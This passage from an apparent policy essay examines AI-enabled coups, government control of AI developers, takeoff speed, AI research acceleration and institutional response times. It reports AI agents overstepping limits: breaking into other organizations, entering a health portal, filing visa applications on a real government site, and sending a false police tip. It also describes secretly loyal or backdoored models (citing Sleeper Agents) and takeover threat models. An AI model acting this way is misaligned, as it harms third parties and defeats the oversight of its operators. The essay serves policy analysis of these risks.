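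State shareholdings have a different weakness. A government that owned half a company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed one of the company's models, and gain when they hindered a competitor. A tax or non-voting shares would give the public income without giving officials control over the company, but officials would still be tempted to protect that income.

Taking control of a company might cost a government much less than buying all of it. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) points out that the US Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". His example is a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and then appoint the board.

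Anthropic's planned structure separates control from ownership much further. A trust will hold one share that elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold another, with 50.1 percent of the vote on other matters. Neither share has a claim on Anthropic's profits, so a court might value the pair far below the $1.4 trillion Anthropic hopes to be worth when it goes public. If the court valued control at 5 percent of that amount, the government would pay $70 billion. The investors would still own nearly all of the company's economic value, and Porcaro thinks their claim to compensation might be surprisingly weak.

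The president would probably need Congress's approval to take over a frontier AI developer. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Porcaro also expects shareholders to sue and engineers to leave. Those departures could defeat the purpose of a takeover today, since a frontier developer depends heavily on its staff, but they would matter less if AI did most of the research.

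By the test above, a takeover that Congress approved, with fair compensation and independent oversight, would be lawful even if unwise. A president who took the two shares on his own, put loyal people on the board and ignored a court's order to return the shares would be seizing power over the company, and might also gain the means to seize power over the country.

### Why coups have needed many people

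An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that one could happen even in an established democracy, and that the group might be as small as one person.

Rulers have always depended on other people to arrest opponents, guard buildings, collect taxes and keep the electricity on. Those people can refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted to end it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag them out and that he hadn't done so. (Yoon denied giving the order.)

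If a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them obey is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. If AI that always obeyed the coup's leader replaced 16 of them, the chance would rise to 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. Real officers don't decide independently. Many wait to see which side is winning, which is one reason coups with only a few committed supporters sometimes succeed. But even officers who only hesitate give opponents time to organize.

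Surveillance has required many people too. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16 million, and even more informants. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time employees, any of whom might quit or leak what they were doing. AI that could read messages and watch cameras would remove most of the need for these people. Anthropic's limit on surveillance therefore matters to the argument about coups, even though nothing suggests that the Pentagon was planning one.

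### How AI could remove that check

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors:

- **AI loyal to one leader.** A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person alone.
- **Secret loyalties.** People who run an AI project could train models to serve them while appearing to work normally. The models might pass every security test, spread through the armed forces and act much later. If AI also designed the next models, it could pass the loyalty on without any engineer noticing.
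- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders could have AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power before others knew that it existed.

The first danger comes mainly from governments and the second from companies. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute feared similar dangers on a smaller scale. The Pentagon worried that a supplier might hide its own preferences inside a military model, and Anthropic worried about a government that needed few people to run its tools of surveillance and force. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, but another company's leaders might sabotage theirs.

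Secret loyalties are the least familiar of the three, but researchers have already built models with simple hidden behaviors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A model that could plan a coup and conceal the plan for years would be much harder to make, and nobody is known to have tried to make one.

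### Whether adoption, rivals or soldiers would stop a coup

Armed forces still consist mostly of people, which is the best reason to doubt that such a coup is close. The Pentagon uses Claude to analyze information, not to replace armed troops. Replacing soldiers would take robots, factories and years of testing, and Fearon's point that new weapons require thousands of human decisions also applies here. This objection is strong for the next few years, but it weakens if AI speeds up manufacturing, or if the plotters need to replace only the people who run communications, surveillance and a few units near the capital. An elected leader might also be able to take power without robots by removing checks one at a time.

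Slow adoption also gives governments time to set rules before AI holds important posts. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. If many units run the same model, one training decision would determine how they all behave. In the example above, a shared model that replaced 16 commanders would have to refuse an illegal order more than 97 percent of the time to be as strong a check as the 16 people.

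The model would also have to recognize an illegal order. A president planning a coup would have lawyers ready to call the order an emergency measure, and a model that refused every disputed order would be useless in a war. A practical rule might be for the model to stop and check with several officials in different branches of government whenever an order concerned the use of force at home.

Competition among companies offers some protection against the second and third risk factors. If the armed forces buy AI from three developers, a secret loyalty in one company's models gives that company's leaders control of only part of the force, and the other companies' models can be used to look for it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend buying from several independent suppliers. The protection disappears if one developer gets so far ahead that the others can't understand what its models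 are doing.

Competition does much less to restrain a government. In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include the "any lawful use" clause. He later told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place as a supplier. When companies compete for a powerful customer, a company that refuses the customer's terms loses the business, and the customer gets the AI from another. A limit that Congress imposed on all of the companies would be harder to get around.

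Armed forces split into separate services are a further obstacle to a coup. American plotters would have to control or neutralize several services, and state governors also command National Guard units. A force that obeyed the plotters might have to fight one that didn't, which most officers would want to avoid. But if every service used the same model for planning and communications, whoever controlled the model could disrupt them all. The services would remain a check only if they kept separate systems and enough trained people to operate without AI.

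Auditors could check a model for secret loyalties before it is deployed. If one audit had a 50 percent chance of finding a secret loyalty, five independent audits would find it about 97 percent of the time, but five that used the same method and had the same blind spot might do no better than one. Outside auditors would need access to the model and its training records, which companies guard closely. Governments might not want outsiders to inspect military systems.

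Davidson and colleagues recommend countering exclusive access by sharing the strongest capabilities with several parties and telling more people what those capabilities are. Legislators, courts and rival agencies could then use similar AI to check a government or company. But sharing would also make the models easier to steal and give more people the means to do harm. Giving these institutions closely supervised access would be safer than releasing dangerous models to everyone.

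The D.C. Circuit's ruling complicates all these plans. A developer that trained a military model to refuse to help with a coup would restrict what the Pentagon could do with it. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a secretary who objected to the restriction might be able to call it manipulation and exclude the company. Congress could prevent this by requiring such refusals in every military model. The rule would then come from elected legislators, and the Pentagon could openly test whether models comply.

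Davidson and colleagues make a good case that AI could remove an old protection against tyranny, though they don't establish how likely that is. Such a coup would need AI that is far more reliable than today's, control of that AI by a few people, and opponents too slow or too weak to respond. Slow adoption makes the necessary reliability unlikely soon. Governments and companies have more influence over who controls the AI, because they are still deciding who may change military models and who may inspect them.

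### Foreign rivalry and emergency power

Competition with China makes each of these checks easier to remove, because a leader can say that any delay helps the enemy. Courts already give officials more freedom during a conflict. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That conflict was the war with Iran, but a government could make the same argument about a race with China, which has no clear beginning or end.

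Wars usually end, and the emergency powers governments claim for them can end too. An AI race might have no clear end, because Qian found that people in Washington can't say how large a lead would be enough. A president who claimed special powers until the United States was safely ahead could therefore keep them indefinitely.

Rivalry also encourages secrecy and concentrated control of AI. To stop Chinese spies and saboteurs, a government might move the best models to a few guarded sites and let only a small group use them. Each precaution would be reasonable, but together they would give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. If that group's AI gave the country a decisive strategic advantage, foreign governments could no longer restrain the group either.

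Competition with China sometimes strengthens a company's position with its own government, because the government needs what the company makes. Officials kept working with Anthropic on Mythos while the Pentagon called the company a threat, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls once Anthropic added a safeguard. A company has this protection only while it is hard to replace.

An emergency can justify fast action without justifying permanent control. Congress could let a president restrict a dangerous model immediately but make the order expire within weeks unless legislators voted to renew it. Judges with security clearances could examine the secret evidence, and someone outside the president's chain of command could keep access to the model while the order was in force. A president facing a real threat from China would lose little under these rules, since Congress would have strong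 reason to renew the order.

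## Warning time: how long between the first signs and an irreversible lead

Emergency powers, sabotage and negotiation can restrain a leader only if somebody sees the danger in time. Warning time, which runs from the first recognized sign of a decisive lead until others can no longer undo it, depends on three things:

- how fast AI improves AI
- how long the leader takes to turn better AI into military or economic power
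- how soon outsiders notice

Count the months from the point at which AI begins to speed up AI research. If the leader needs *a* months to get far ahead and *p* more to turn that into power, and outsiders notice in month *n*, then

warning time = a + p − n.

Suppose the leader takes six months to get far ahead and four more to use its advantage, so its lead becomes irreversible in month 10. Outsiders who recognize the signs in month 4 have six months to act. If using the advantage takes 30 months instead of four, the lead becomes irreversible in month 36 and the same outsiders have 32 months.

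| Outsiders recognize the signs | Warning if the lead is irreversible in month 10 | Warning if it is irreversible in month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 6 months | 32 months |
| Month 9 | 1 month | 27 months |
| Month 13 | None | 23 months |

If outsiders notice five months later, they lose most of a short warning period but only a small part of a long one. The formula may also overstate the time available, because a leader that expects its AI to succeed can start building factories before the AI is ready.

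### The case for a short warning

Researchers call the transition from AI that can do AI research to superintelligence a "takeoff". Its speed is separate from its date, so a later takeoff could give less warning than an earlier one. For example, superintelligence could arrive in 2030 after a three-year takeoff, or in 2040 after a three-month one.

The best-known account of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In it, AI that outperforms human coders, AI that outperforms human researchers and superintelligence all arrive within months of each other in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. A story this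 specific is unlikely to come true in every detail, but people can check its predictions.

The forecasters have since revised their views in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They also added a delay they had left out, the time a developer needs to train a model again before it benefits from a better training method. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast.

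That update also has a simple model of when the automated coder will arrive. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so that *u* − 1 is AI's contribution. If the contribution doubles every *d* months and an automated coder corresponds to a factor of *U*, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speedup of 2 today, a required speedup of 20, and a doubling time of five months for AI's contribution, which is the speedup minus 1. That contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast today, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the wait would be about 44 months. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers now can move the estimated date by nearly two years.

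In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect fast change even without a takeoff of this kind. They argue that AI that can substitute for human researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if compute soon stops growing, algorithms improve more slowly and AI doesn't speed up its own development. At ten times the usual pace, the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests would have lasted about five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new weapons and other inventions to force governments into one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

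If their argument is right, AI would shorten the second stage, in which a leader turns AI into power. But this applies only to delays caused by research, and much of the time between an invention and its use is spent building it, testing it and training people to use it.

### The case for a long warning

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the main case for slower change. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting them, and argues that adoption moves only as fast as people and organizations can change. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors saw large gains only decades later, once they had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with adoption slowest where mistakes can kill people.

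Recent industrial history fits this account. TSMC announced its first Arizona chip factory in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat in 2015. The 30 months in the example above is shorter than either of these periods. AI could speed up the design of a factory or an aircraft, but the makers would still have to pour concrete, fly prototypes and train crews.

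Competition can shorten such delays. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that procurement rules, aversion to risk and a preference for human control may slow military adoption. But he thinks the disadvantages of waiting will become intolerable once rivals stop waiting. Ukrainian drone makers have changed their designs within weeks to meet soldiers' needs. In 2024, xAI put a data center with 100,000 chips into operation in about four months, partly by using an existing building.

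Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also concerns the pace of a whole economy, but a leader needs only one fast route to power. A developer could use a model for hacking as soon as it finished training, even if most businesses had not yet adopted the previous one. The case for a long warning is therefore strong for economic dominance and weapons that need factories, but weak for cyberattacks. An advantage in hacking alone would probably not defeat a nuclear-armed rival, so the slower routes still matter for the most extreme outcomes.

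### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

Until 2026, both sides had little direct evidence. Developers have since begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development, and Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave the share of research tasks that the company's agents finish unaided. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 25 percent when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users.

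These figures measure how often agents complete the tasks researchers choose to give them. The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. This is a much smaller change than the doubling in the success rate.

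Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

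METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR has several doubts about its result, including that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

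Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls, where users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, but both numbers could be right. Suppose AI makes half the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, including waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, so the company moves only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the company would move only twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a similar limit in his calculation. He infers from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges each day that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

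Further acceleration thus depends on whether AI can take over the slower half. That half includes choosing experiments, where AI may be catching up with people. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at this skill on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, though iXBT quotes one who doubts this will last.

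Inventing a new method is harder. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with an agent, and one researcher's idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Colleagues who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

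In an earlier contest, agents also added little to what people had done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to beat a public speed record for training a small language model, with up to $10,000 for each attempt. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The best two models made training only about 1 and 1.5 percent faster.

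This evidence suggests that AI is useful for carrying out well-defined research and may be getting good at choosing experiments, but that it contributed few original methods in 2026. The evidence doesn't rule out rapid change. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, and developers already use newer models than the ones in METR's contest.

### Faster pretraining

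In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by the loss, which falls as predictions improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's record of pretraining losses. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. The improvement accelerated steeply in 2026.

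The change looks sharp partly because earlier progress on this measure had been slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI was making progress mainly by training models to reason. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

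Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan compared it with scores on his company's index, and the Chinese site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
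| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, which is more than a year of progress at Epoch's rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores lower than o3. Although the steep fall in OpenAI's loss is good evidence that one ingredient of AI is improving much faster, it is poor evidence that AI as a whole is.

### What forecasters got wrong

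Several experts moved their forecasts closer during 2026. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that some had thought self-improving AI was further off until METR's assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo had already moved his date for the automated coder more than a year closer. Progress in mathematics was also hard to predict. The Free Press Journal describes how OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgraded model began to answer long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have been sure beforehand that such abilities would appear at that level of loss.

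Specialists in measuring AI also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, though. The *AI 2027* scenario was one of them, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the scenario and events is growing. Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can finish on its own, measured by the time a person would need. Naam compared such projections with OpenAI's internal data on tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. The length of tasks they could complete at that rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied, because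 real research is messier than a benchmark.

Some forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests with clear answers, and some who extrapolated from such tests overestimated how well it would do ordinary work. Because of the first error, governments should expect AI to have dangerous technical skills sooner than they currently estimate. Neither error is much help in estimating how long an army will take to use those skills.

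### What outsiders can see

A rival or a legislature can respond only to progress it knows about. The three internal models that METR examined at Anthropic finished training between July and October, so the first was at least three months old when the public learned of it on November 5. These models changed how fast progress appeared to be. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed.

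Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, and METR's assessment appeared 13 months later. Anthropic's technical documents for two recent models contained earlier hints, reporting speedups of at least 1.5 times and of 1.7 times. But a 13-month delay would leave no warning if a lead became irreversible ten months after an acceleration began. In December 2026, 14 months after this one began, nobody has an irreversible lead, so it did not produce one within ten months, though the count would restart if a steeper acceleration began.

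A steeper rise would also be easier to spot. In February 2026, Anthropic's best model scored about 153 on its index. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored about 161, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. At the earlier trend of 15.5 points a year, the rise would have been less than three points, so the new score was more than five points above the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to tell what that meant, because a single model might reflect an unusually large increase in compute.

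His caution was reasonable. If the pace doubles permanently, models pull ahead of the old trend by about 1.3 points a month and take more than four months to get as far ahead of it as Mythos did in one jump. If the pace quadruples, they take about six weeks. Smaller accelerations will therefore take analysts longer to confirm, but they also leave more time to respond.

Public measures of AI progress don't always agree. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four metrics show faster progress from about when developers began training models to reason. The fourth, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, shows no change. A government that relied on one index could miss a real acceleration or wrongly conclude that one had occurred.

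Companies have reasons to hide the rest. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it had not reached that rate. METR's estimate three months later was close to it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker one to hide the rate of progress, which Anthropic did allow METR to publish.

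Spies may detect the first signs earlier than the public. If China can follow American developers' technical work, as Delaney expects, Beijing could know about an acceleration before Congress does. An intelligence agency can act on a secret warning by planning sabotage, but courts, legislators and treaty negotiators mostly need evidence they can discuss openly. If espionage is the main source of warning, the institutions that could settle the conflict peacefully will get that warning last.

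### Whether a faster race is safer

A shorter warning may not be worse for peace, because faster progress would also shorten the ambiguous period before AGI, which Sarah Kreps considers the most dangerous. Her example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also thinks that once AGI exists, it could help governments by simulating how the other side would see a blockade or a sanction.

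Brundage, in the same volume, sees the speed as the danger. Companies in a hurry test their models less. In 2023 some kept a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Governments would also have less time. The Cold War became more stable only after years of work on doctrine and diplomacy, whereas AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before anyone understands what is happening.

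Whether speed lowers the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the risk in each year. Suppose a slow path takes 20 years and carries a 1 percent chance of war each year, for a total risk of about 18 percent. A fast path of three years is safer if its yearly risk is 5 percent, which totals about 14 percent, but more dangerous if its yearly risk is 10 percent, which totals about 27 percent. The two paths are equally risky when the fast path's yearly risk is about 6.5 percent.

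Their forecasts also differ. Kreps, writing in 2025, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so speeding it up would remove decades of ambiguity. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, most of the period that worries Kreps will be over soon anyway, and going faster would gain little.

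Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can follow AI progress through published evaluations, the amount of compute in use and disclosures about models. The race has not met this condition. Progress sped up in 2026 while developers kept their best models internal and redacted the evidence. Brundage has the stronger case under these conditions, because rivals have less time and must still guess how far others have advanced. The agreed standards and inspections he recommends would also provide much of the openness that Kreps wants.

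On Delaney's view, China would attack only if American progress were slow enough to notice and fast enough to fear, so both very fast and very slow takeoffs make a war over AI less likely. Suppose China needs five months to recognize the danger and prepare an attack, and can keep up by copying if the takeoff lasts more than two years:

| Length of the American takeoff | China's position | Danger of an attack |
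|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Understands too late to act | Low, but the United States may dominate |
| 12 months | Has seven months in which to act | High |
| 36 months | Stays close behind | Low, because no lead becomes decisive |

Delaney says a sudden breakthrough could catch China unprepared, but that this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. The jump to Mythos makes such a breakthrough somewhat less surprising, although a gain of eight points is far from decisive.

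If better intelligence let China recognize the danger and prepare in only two months, it could attack even during the three-month takeoff, which would otherwise end before it was ready. In the 12-month takeoff, it would have ten months left to act instead of seven, and both governments could use the extra three to negotiate.

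## Response time: how fast governments, courts and treaties have acted

Extra months of warning help only if an institution can finish something useful in that time. Its response time has four stages: noticing the danger, deciding what to do, acting, and verifying that the action worked. Warning time begins when any outsider, such as a spy or a blogger, recognizes the signs of a decisive lead. The noticing stage lasts from then until the news reaches someone with the power to respond.

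A response comes in time if the four stages together take less than the warning time. Suppose a legislature takes two months to learn of a danger, six to pass a law, two to put it into effect and two to check that companies comply, for a total of 12 months. If legislators had passed the law beforehand, with a trigger that an official could apply in two weeks, the total would fall to six and a half months. That is still too slow for a six-month warning, so the government would also have to learn of the danger sooner.

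Treaties have generally been slow, but some officials and judges have acted much faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

### Where the time goes

Officials can decide on an emergency order and issue it within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. The Commerce Department imposed export controls three days later, and Anthropic shut the model off. Officials then took 18 days to check and negotiate a remedy and lift the controls, six times as long as it had taken to find the problem and issue the order.

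When a developer doesn't know what its AI has done, the longest delay is in discovering it. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had got into an Australian health portal, and another 30 to tell the government.

Most of the time in a court case goes to deciding it, because judges have to hear both sides. Anthropic sued ten days after the February 27 orders that cut it off from government work, and won an injunction 17 days later. Judge Lin ruled on the merits 154 days after the injunction. A court also can't act until somebody with a legal stake brings a case, and a foreign government worried about an American training run would have no obvious way to bring one.

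A law usually takes longer. Congress took almost a year after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act, largely because its members disagreed about whether the military or civilians should control the technology. Carrying out the decision was again faster than making it, and the new civilian commission took over the bomb program five months later.

A treaty can take more than a decade to go from proposal to entry into force. Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. The resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force 20 months later. Verification has continued since then and has sometimes failed, as it did when Iraq hid its enrichment program.

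| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Release, June 9, 2026 | Order, June 12 | 3 days |
| Lifting of those controls | Order, June 12, 2026 | June 30 | 18 days |
| Injunction for Anthropic | Orders, February 27, 2026 | March 26 | 27 days |
| Federal AI task force | OpenAI admits the Hugging Face attack, July 21, 2026 | Announcement, October 4 | 75 days |
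| OpenAI's report to Australia | Intrusion, June 18, 2026 | September 10 | 84 days |
| Merits ruling for Anthropic | Orders, February 27, 2026 | August 27 | 181 days |
| Baruch Plan | Presentation, June 1946 | UN commission's vote, December 1946 | 6½ months, without Soviet agreement |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | End of the Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Agreement, June 1963 | 8 months, and 10 until it worked |
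| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Signature, August 1946 | 12 months |
| Nuclear suppliers' export rules | India's test, May 1974 | Publication, early 1978 | Over 3½ years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | Entry into force, March 1970 | Over 11 years |

The starting points differ, so small differences in the table mean little. A later starting date would make some responses look quicker. For example, the delay for the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a little over seven years if it were measured from the missile crisis.

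The table includes the Baruch Plan as a case where a commitment problem, rather than a lack of time, prevented agreement. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, inspect it, and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side asked the other to trust a promise that nobody could enforce, and another year of talks would not have changed that. By the end of 1946 the plan was effectively dead.

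### Washington's response to rogue agents

After OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, three other companies (Anthropic, Meta and Google) disclosed within two months that their own models had broken into other organizations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Google's break-ins took place in May, and the company disclosed them in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

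At the end of September, leaders of the largest AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal tests, outside audits and reviews by their boards. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.

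The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends in mid-February 2027, almost seven months after OpenAI's admission. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on the risks and discussed no new laws or rules.

Most of the early work has gone into the notice stage. The force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael of the Pentagon in charge of designing a reporting system. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator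 set. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The agencies also included near misses and asked developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with.

The definition covers events that rules about cyberattacks would miss. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. No hacker was involved, and nobody broke into the department's systems.

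In another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A strict duty to report at once would have shortened the delay by only a week or two, whereas better monitoring inside the company could have shortened it by two months.

The government also wants companies to be candid while it investigates them. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also plans to question their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-leads the force that asks for the reports. Michael led the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic. Hoefer points out that a frank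 account of what engineers knew and when would be as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident.

Officials seem to have recognized the problem. In October the force warned that it would not tolerate late notification. On November 12 it urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report. At the same meeting, Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reports.

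Verification of companies' safety claims has hardly begun. Scott Kupor, another leader of the task force, wants the government to check the claims itself, possibly with help from outside auditors. He told CNBC that slowing AI development would not stop other countries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The US government took about ten weeks to go from a public scandal to a voluntary accord and a task force. It still has no standing procedure for halting a dangerous training run, though the June export controls show that it might improvise one.

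### Talks with China

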